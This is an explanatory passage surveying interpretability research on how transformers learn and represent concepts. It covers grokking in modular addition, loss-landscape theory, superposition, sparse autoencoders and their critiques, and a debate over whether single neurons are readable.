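For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorises. The excluded loss falls along with the training loss, and the five frequencies play no part.

From then until about epoch 9,400, the rotation circuit forms. The ordinary training and test losses stay flat, so someone watching only those would think nothing was happening. But the restricted loss begins to fall, and the excluded loss rises because the network relies more and more on the five frequencies to get its training pairs right.

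In the clean-up phase, which lasts until about epoch 14,000, the network loses its memorised answers. The test loss drops suddenly only in this phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this analysis, attributes the delay to interference: the general method was already present, but output from the memorised answers acted as noise on unfamiliar pairs.

So a sudden jump in behaviour can come from a mechanism that grew slowly. This offers some reassurance to people who worry that models acquire abilities without warning, since the weights may show early signs. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come. They could compute the restricted loss at epoch 2,000 only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network would use.

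### A different method for the same sum

It would be natural to conclude that rotation is simply what transformers learn when they learn to add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) complicates that conclusion. It calls the method above the Clock and describes another, the Pizza, which also places numbers on circles but combines them differently. Where the Clock multiplies sines and cosines, the Pizza averages the two points:

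½ [cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

and likewise for the sines. The direction of the average depends on a + b, as it should, but its length depends on a − b. At frequency 35, for instance, the points for 40 and 90 are about 175 degrees apart, so their average lies almost at the centre of the circle, with a length of 0.04. It says very little about the sum, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. At frequency 14 the length is 0.82. A Pizza network's confidence therefore varies with the difference between the two numbers, which gives an analyst a way to tell the methods apart.

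Both kinds of network can get every answer right. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a change in the training settings can be enough to produce a different mechanism. The number of frequencies also varies, from between three and eight in one-layer transformers to about half as many as there are numbers in one-layer MLP-only networks, which would be 56 here. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of which algorithm a network uses, and an explanation of one trained network may be wrong about another.

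How much these differences matter depends on how coarsely one describes an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the networks share a single abstract method. Clock and Pizza networks do both turn numbers into angles and use several frequencies to settle on an answer. The similarities extend beyond ordinary transformers trained on symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking, periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that does sums with pictures of numbers.

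### Pressure from the data and from weight decay

The simplest explanation is that such structure lowers the loss on the training data. Names and phrases often recur in text, so almost every training step reinforces weights that help copy them. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this by changing how much each training token counts towards the loss of a language model with 3 million weights. They first estimated which tokens are most closely tied to the induction circuit. The circuit formed sooner when those tokens counted more, and later or not at all when they counted less.

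But the training data alone doesn't determine which of several methods a network learns, or in what order. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studies transformers trained to predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The transformers begin by giving every symbol the same probability. Next they learn to count how often each symbol has appeared in the sequence so far, which helps a little. Later they switch rapidly to the correct method, counting which symbol tends to follow which. The study finds evidence that the simpler method delays the correct one. The simpler method already removes some of the error, so the correct one may have less to gain at first.

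The adding network first memorises the training pairs. The need to fit the data cannot explain why it later abandons this method, because the memorised answers are already correct on every training pair. Nanda and colleagues point to weight decay, a common addition to the optimiser that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weights persist only if the gradient keeps rebuilding them, which favours methods that need less total weight, and the rotation circuit needs less than memorisation does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats training as a competition between two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and suggests that no other family matters much for this task.

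The experiments support this reasonably well. The sum of squared weights falls while the rotation circuit forms and drops sharply during clean-up. With less weight decay, grokking takes much longer, and in Nanda and colleagues' networks it never happened without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a penalty or restriction that discourages overfitting). With enough training pairs, the network generalises without a delay, as one would expect if memorising more pairs requires larger weights but rotation does not. Nanda and colleagues also cite a study in which grokking arose from an instability in the optimiser, with no explicit penalty, so weight decay is probably one cause among several.

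### The shape of the loss landscape

Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms during training, has a more general theory to offer. It starts from the loss landscape, which assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights. Around a trained network, some changes to the weights raise the loss steeply and others leave it unchanged, for example because a change in one weight cancels a change in another. The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. If V is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then as ε becomes small, V shrinks roughly in proportion to

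ε^λ

If a network has two weights, u and v, and the loss is u² + v², both weights have to be close to zero. The acceptable settings form a disc, and λ is 1, so making the tolerance ε a hundred times smaller makes the disc's area a hundred times smaller. If the loss is (u + v)², an equal decrease in v cancels any increase in u. The acceptable settings form a strip, and λ is ½, so the same change in ε makes the strip only ten times narrower. A low λ therefore means that many settings work equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

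The theory behind the coefficient, singular learning theory, concerns Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights according to how well they fit the data. With n training examples, the solution with most of the probability is, roughly, the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.5 and a coefficient of 10, while a better one has a loss of 0.4 and a coefficient of 50. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution is favored because its simplicity outweighs its errors. Above about 3,200 examples, the better one is favored. Learning can therefore proceed in stages, because the favored solution changes at a particular point even though both existed all along. When two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient is favored.

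But networks learn by gradient descent, which is connected to Bayesian inference only by analogy. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore tested the idea on a two-layer language model with 3 million weights and no MLPs, similar to the one in which Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads. They estimated λ throughout training and, without looking at any attention head, divided the run into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off.

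The stages fit the model's development well. In the first, it learns which token tends to follow which, and in the second, common longer phrases. Previous-token heads form in the third and induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning improves, so the two heads of the induction circuit form in the order the circuit uses them. Runs with other random seeds divided in similar ways. Still, a match in timing is the same sort of evidence Olsson and colleagues had for their large models, and it does not show that the landscape drives the change.

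Wang and Murfet trained networks to recognise correctly nested brackets. Two rules fit all the training data, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" satisfies only the second. They calculated which training examples raise one solution's learning coefficient more than the other's. Many were sequences that are almost correctly nested or have almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When they adjusted the mix of training examples accordingly and retrained, the proportion of networks that learned each rule changed as the theory predicts. This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, but changing the data affects more than the learning coefficient, so the experiment can't fully isolate the cause.

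### A test in a model with a billion weights

These experiments all use tiny networks, but the same family of measurements can be run on larger ones. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measures how the slack in each part of Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million weights, responds to particular tokens. It finds clusters that correspond to hundreds of patterns in text, from basic syntax to the conventions of mathematics and code, and reports that they persist in larger models. To find out whether the geometry reflects mechanisms, however, researchers need a mechanism they have identified by other means.

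*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) makes this comparison in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. The task is again to match brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the model should predict ")" as the next closing bracket. Pythia-1B learned this only in part, as a by-product of training on text and source code. With four types of bracket, its top prediction is the correct closing bracket about 60% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which would often be legal too.

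Using interventions alone, Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components out of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. Early components encode each bracket and record which ones are still open. Later components identify the type of bracket that has to close and turn it into a prediction. When the researchers deleted the directions that carry the record of open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

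Finding a quantity in a network's activations does not prove that training put it there. Ji and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to read the current nesting depth from the residual stream, and it already worked well at the checkpoint from before training, when all the weights were random. The distance back to the last unclosed bracket, however, was almost unreadable at the start and became readable during training.

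Next they measured how much the model's predictions change on average when they slightly disturb each component's weights at each checkpoint. If geometry follows mechanism, this sensitivity should rise and fall with the damage caused by removing the component. Changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when the researchers compared a component's sensitivity with the typical damage across the whole model. Much of the agreement therefore comes from trends that all components share, so it is of little use for determining when a particular part of the circuit forms.

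A count of the constrained directions in a component's weights, the quantity closest to the learning coefficient, was better at telling components apart. But it barely tracked the growth of the bracket circuit, with a correlation of 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which a count of directions doesn't measure.

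The researchers also question how others have estimated the coefficient in large models. The usual method samples settings near the trained weights, but at this scale the samples move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, so they no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained network. With more careful sampling, estimates at the final checkpoint ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation, with a correlation of 0.64 on artificial bracket strings. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

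## In what units does a trained transformer represent concepts?

The neuron is the obvious candidate. If each neuron responded to one concept, an analyst could label every neuron in a model's MLPs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier of this kind, in which one neuron responds only to the colour red, another only to left-facing curves and another only to dog snouts. Some neurons in image networks come close to this. Elhage and colleagues thought such neurons were rare in large language models, but some researchers now claim that most neurons have a single main meaning.

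A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In one small language model, for example, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An analyst who sees that this neuron is active can't tell which of the four the model has detected, and removing it may disturb how the model handles all four. Two hypotheses address this problem. The first is that the units of representation are directions in activation space, which need not line up with neurons. The second explains how a model could have more of these directions than it has neurons.

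### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation itself, and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum:

activation ≈ strength of feature 1 × direction 1 + strength of feature 2 × direction 2 + …

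If this is right, an analyst can estimate how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, and can strengthen the feature by adding more of that direction. The best-known evidence comes from models older than the transformer that assign a vector to each word. In some of them, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lands close to the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction.

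A neuron is a special case of a direction, with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. There is some reason to expect features in the hidden layer of an MLP to line up with neurons, because the function that replaces negative numbers with zero acts on each neuron separately. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so there is no such reason to expect features to line up with them.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis that transformers represent concepts as directions. In the strong version, directions are the best description of every concept, while in the weak version they describe only some. They find good support for the weak version but cite counterexamples to the strong one, including features that form curves.

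### Five features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. Similarly, a model that gave every feature a direction at right angles to all the others could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features by letting their directions overlap slightly. When one feature is present, those with overlapping directions also appear slightly present, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features will seldom be present together. Polysemantic neurons follow from superposition, since a neuron that lies partly along many directions responds to all of the corresponding features.

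Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested the idea on a model small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of made-up features, each of them zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into fewer numbers, h, and then tries to recover it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction, and b contains one adjustable constant per feature. ReLU, which MLP neurons also use, sets negative values to zero. Training lowers the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

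When a model has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it represents depends on how often they occur. When all five are usually present, it represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When the features are equally important and each is present 5% of the time, it represents all five, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so if the directions have length 1, their dot product is cos 72° = 0.31. Corners that aren't neighbours have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.81. The table gives the values the model would recover with b set to zero, when the features on the left are present at full strength.

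| Present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the model reads A correctly and reads its neighbours B and E as faintly present. The readings for C and D would be −0.81, but ReLU sets them to zero, so they add no error. Without ReLU, the negative readings count as errors, and Elhage and colleagues show that the model then never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

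The model can also remove the false 0.31 by making b negative and the directions a little longer. With directions 1.2 times as long and b at −0.45, A alone at full strength reads as 1 and all the others read as 0. But A at half strength then reads as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained model has a slightly negative b, a compromise between removing false readings and preserving weak signals.

The last row of the table shows a failure, because A and C are present but the strongest reading is for B, which is absent. Sparsity makes such failures rare enough to tolerate. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 2% of inputs.

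Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets. In the pentagon, each gets 2/5. In larger versions of the model, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features formed small groups with shares such as 1/2 (two features pointing in opposite directions), 2/3 (triangles) and 3/4 (tetrahedra). The model jumps between such arrangements as sparsity changes. If one feature in the pentagon becomes rare enough, the model drops it and arranges the other four as two opposed pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" of real networks, and wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise.

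The toy model assumes that features occur independently, which they rarely do in language. A text that mentions a goalkeeper probably also mentions football. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) extends the model to features that tend to occur together, and finds that their interference can help. When two features usually appear in the same texts and their directions overlap, their readings support each other. The resulting arrangements reproduce some of the geometry that researchers see in real language models, which an account based only on avoiding interference would not predict.

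### How many features can fit

A space with many dimensions has many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In GPT-3's 12,288-dimensional residual stream, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√12,288, or 0.009, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out the limits. Suppose there are m possible features, at most k of them are present at once, and a later layer must recover each one with a dot product, to within a fixed error. They prove that the number of dimensions d then need grow no faster than

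k² × log m

and that no arrangement can do much better. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles the logarithm, so it roughly doubles this bound. Doubling the number of features present at once roughly quadruples it. The limit on a model is therefore mainly how many things it must keep track of at the same moment, and the total number of concepts it knows matters far less. If a later stage could use any method to recover the features, rather than a dot product, the required dimensions would grow roughly in proportion to k instead of its square.

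The proof also shows that features don't need nearly perpendicular directions, contrary to a common simplification. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1), directions only 45 degrees apart. A dot product with (1, −1) still measures "cat" without interference from "happy", and one with (0, 1) measures "happy" without interference from "cat". The vector that reads one feature must be nearly perpendicular to the direction that writes another. A concept can therefore have two correct directions, one for detecting it and one for adding it.

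These results show that superposition is possible and would be useful. It is still unclear whether it explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also distinguishes the observed patterns from the proposed explanation, and notes that much of the evidence is indirect or comes from models whose features were known in advance. For a trained language model, nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

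### Why directions work

A dot product can recover a concept from a transformer, even though every layer applies non-linear functions. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason. A neuron applies a dot product to its input, so it can pick up a feature in a single step if that feature is represented as a direction. The network would need extra layers to extract a feature encoded in a more complicated way.

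*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves a version of this. An attention head's value and output matrices, and the final matrix that produces the scores, only multiply and add. Suppose one of them detects that a text is about France by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed list of numbers w. If two texts give the same result, their residual streams can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information about France that this component uses must therefore lie along w in every text, whether the text names the country or mentions a trip to Marseille.

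To test whether the final matrix forces a transformer to represent concepts as directions, researchers replaced it with an MLP in a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, a task related to modular addition. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear formula trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. The numbers also didn't lie on a circle, as they do in ordinary networks trained on such tasks. With some random seeds the circle appeared anyway, and in those runs the linear formula worked. This suggests that a model with a non-linear final layer can represent concepts as directions but doesn't have to.

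The researchers also checked a practical consequence of the theorem. If "France" always lies along the same direction, the activation for the word itself should reveal that direction. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, they compared the activations for category names with those for indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the kind of category, a description matched its own category's name better than the names of other categories.

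The theorem assumes that some later component reads the feature linearly. It explains well why directions are common, but it can't establish that every feature has one, since MLP neurons also apply a threshold. In an alternative account, which Saurez and colleagues attribute to Jiang and colleagues (2024), next-token prediction and gradient descent favour linear representations. The two causes could well act together, though the experiment with the MLP reader suggests that training alone does not guarantee linear representations.

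### Sparse autoencoders

An analyst still has to find out which directions a particular model uses. In the pentagon example, someone who could see only the pairs of numbers in h would not know in advance that there were five features, but most of the pairs would lie along five rays from the origin because the features are sparse. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find this kind of pattern. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them.

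To train one, researchers choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream halfway through the layers, run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations there. The SAE then processes each activation h in two steps:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i), for every feature i

ĥ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

The encoder, in the top line, computes how active each of the F dictionary features is. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each feature's direction d_i by its activity and adds up the results, with a constant c, to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts e, b, d and c to minimise

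loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + … + f_F |d_F|)

where the bars denote length. The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features. The number λ sets the balance between them. The lengths |d_i| are there to close a loophole, because otherwise the SAE could make every f tiny and every d huge, and avoid the penalty without using fewer features.

The pentagon shows how the penalty selects the right directions. An activation that points exactly at corner A can be written as 1 × A, with a penalty of λ. It can also be written as 1.62 × B + 1.62 × E, a mixture of A's two neighbours, but the penalty is then 3.24 λ, so training favours the single feature.

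The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature. If a feature's true strength is 1, the loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Later designs avoid this. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and instead kept the k most active features for each token, setting the others to zero.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

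The SAE returns feature directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they share. When there are millions of features, they leave most of this work to a language model, which proposes a description and then predicts the feature's activity on new text.

In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus score about a thousand passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text), and passages that strongly activated the feature scored high. Weaker activations also occurred on references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.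 The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

Such scores show that when the feature is active, the text is about the bridge. They are weaker evidence that the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. Gao and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a description can be too broad and still score well. One feature in earlier work was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "the word stop" got a high score. The problem grows with the size of the dictionary, because the features become more specific.

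Steering tests whether the model uses the feature. The researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value while Claude answered questions on other subjects, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had named the feature from texts in which it was active and intervened where it was not, so the result matched a prediction about cases they had not used to name it.

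Another feature was active on computer functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers gave Claude a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. With the addition feature raised to five times its natural maximum, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The feature probably wouldn't have this effect if it were only a by-product of the analysis. But because the setting was so far above the natural range, the experiment doesn't show how much the feature contributes in ordinary use.

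### The dictionaries of 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features, roughly | Features that split from "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
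| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Each dictionary used fewer than 300 features for an average token and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features were much easier to interpret than neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so most of the sampled features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

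Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has its own feature depends mainly on how often it occurs in the training text, and partly on the size of the dictionary. The researchers estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. They also point out that a combination of other features can identify a concept that lacks its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

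In June 2024, researchers at OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They kept the share of dead features to 7% by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains the dead ones.

Gao and colleagues also tested how much of the information GPT-4 uses was in the dictionary, by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model ran. On a common measure, the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the activations are set to zero. This measure is lenient, because zeroing the residual stream destroys the model and almost any reconstruction does much better. They preferred to compare against models trained with less compute, and found that GPT-4 running on reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model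 trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. What the dictionary leaves out therefore contributes a lot to the model's performance, even if it is a small part of the activations. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries for the same accuracy, and that some of the error seemed likely to remain at any dictionary size.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the state of a model at one point, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from one state to the next. Suppose a dictionary before an MLP contains "Paris" and a dictionary after it contains "France". The analyst still has to find out how thousands of polysemantic neurons connected the two. Transcoders, which researchers introduced in 2024, address this by changing the target. They use nearly the same equations as an SAE, but take the input of an MLP and learn to predict its output:

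f_i = ReLU(e_i · MLP input + b_i)

MLP output ≈ c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Each feature then has a readable condition for becoming active and a readable effect, and the whole set can stand in for the MLP.

Information often stays in the residual stream through many layers, so separate dictionaries for each layer end up with the same feature repeatedly. In a cross-layer transcoder, a design from 2025, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can replace a long chain of near-copies. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular answer.

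The cost is high, because every layer needs a separate set of directions for each layer after it. For a model with L layers, a residual stream of d numbers and e × d features per layer, Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

e × d² × (L² + 3L) / 2

For a model the size of GPT-3 with e at 32, this comes to about 23 trillion weights, about 130 times as many as GPT-3 has. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion weights, the training took about 3,800 hours on a high-end graphics chip. The substitution is also far from exact. When researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. To match the original on one prompt, they had to copy the original's attention patterns and add correction terms for the remaining errors.

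Crosscoders, also from 2024, use a single list of features for several layers. The encoder combines information from all the layers, and a separate decoder for each layer rebuilds that layer's activations from the shared list. This shows whether a feature stays the same or changes from layer to layer. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models together to look for features that only one of them has.

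### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features match. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likens an SAE to a microscope for language models, but two good microscopes should show the same cells. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, as do broad groups of related features, while rare and specific ones vary. Researchers can therefore train several dictionaries and rely on what they share, though this takes several times the compute. But the mismatch suggests that many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well. If so, a low loss doesn't show which one, if any, lists the features the model uses. The mathematical guarantees for recovering a true dictionary require that its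 directions overlap little, and in language models they probably overlap a lot.

Dictionaries of different sizes also divide concepts more or less finely. The single San Francisco feature in the small Claude dictionary became eleven in the large one. Defenders can reply that both levels of detail are correct, as with maps at different scales. Some splits look like improvements, such as when a feature for "bank" divides into investment banks and river banks, but others only produce features for particular words. In either case, there is no obvious dictionary size at which the features match the model's own units.

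Absorption is a worse problem, because it makes a feature's name wrong. One SAE feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The penalty in the loss causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation is their sum. Using both features adds a penalty of 2λ, while using one feature that points along the sum adds only 1.41λ, so the SAE builds the first letter into the feature for "short" and leaves the general feature off. Anyone who relied on the general feature to detect words starting with S would miss "short". A similar gap in a feature for deception could be dangerous. Analysts can look for such gaps by comparing the feature with a linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples of the concept, but they must already know which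 concept to look for.

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights yield features that automated methods can describe, with scores similar to those for trained models. A random embedding table still gives each token its own vector, so a feature for a particular word can exist before any training, much as Ji and colleagues could read nesting depth from an untrained Pythia. An SAE can therefore find structure that comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned, which undermines the use of readability scores as evidence of learned concepts. The steering experiments are less affected, because the addition feature changed Claude's answer to a specific and meaningful wrong one, and a model with random weights has no meaningful answers to change.

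For many researchers, the most damaging criticism of SAEs was practical. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAE features did, and it made basic SAE research a lower priority. Saurez and colleagues cite an evaluation in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting concepts, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that SAEs often do worse. Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction hasn't reliably helped.

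The usual reply is that these comparisons favour the probe, because a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, while an SAE can find concepts that nobody had listed. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods for known concepts and SAEs for exploration. Directions fitted to examples also have faults. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that if the examples of one concept tend to contain another, the fitted direction will mix the two. Google DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, later in 2025. The reply is reasonable for exploration, but accepting it means giving up the early hope that a dictionary would be the best tool for every purpose because it contained the model's real concepts.

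## Can single neurons be read after all?

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on the neuron too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire and previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped establish the view he now rejects. He claims that most neurons in large language models do one main job. If he is right, analysts could read a model's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

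Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) points out that the essay separates observations from proposed explanations and from speculation. The blogger thezvi quotes the argument at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata thinks that networks learn by grouping similar things together and, contrary to the superposition hypothesis, don't also pack unrelated things into the same neurons. He finds neurons in modern models much easier to read than people expect. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, because each neuron an analyst understands limits what its neighbours could mean. He calls the conclusion that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

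### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata's best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, he and his co-authors used it as a clear example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle.

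This reading makes predictions about pictures without cats or cars that someone who knew only the label "cats and cars" would not make. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

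The 2020 paper had considered whether the neuron detects a feature that cats and cars share, and concluded that it does not. It used feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the paper took these to be what the neuron detects. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature underlying both.

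The two readings are therefore closer than the headlines suggest, but an experiment could distinguish them. If the neuron detects only V shapes, a plain V on a blank background should activate it about as strongly as a cat's face with the same outline. If whiskers and headlights also matter, the cat and the car should activate it more strongly than the plain V. In that case, "V shape" would describe what the images that most activate the neuron have in common, but not everything the neuron computes.

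Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose cars, dogs and other objects can share. He recommends trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. This is sensible advice, since a network trained on pixels won't necessarily divide images into the categories that English has words for.

Another study of the same network favours sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers, where many neurons respond to curves at particular angles. The autoencoders found further curve detectors at angles that no single neuron covered, and they split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. An autoencoder could also split a genuine V detector into "V on a cat" and "V on a car", so the splitting doesn't settle the dispute. The additional curve detectors are a bigger problem for Cammarata's view,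 because they suggest that the network represents some things only in combinations of neurons, so a complete list of neuron labels would omit them.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings are the result of what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains others during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An analyst who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

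Sometimes the link between the texts that activate a neuron is hard to see because the analyst can't read them. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali revealed a connection to "pr" as well.

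This is good evidence that some neurons are more coherent than they look. It is harder to know when to stop looking for a link, because an analyst can connect almost any two things through enough intermediate steps. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, then suggests that the link is that all are produced in Italy. He means to show that a hidden link may exist, but the example also shows how easily a person can supply one afterwards, so a proposed label needs testing on text or images that the analyst did not use to find it.

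Part of the disagreement is about how to count a neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method for grouping the texts that strongly activate a neuron and explaining each group separately. The method would probably give the "iy" neuron three explanations, while Cammarata would count one neuron with a few related meanings. Both descriptions could predict the neuron's activity equally well.

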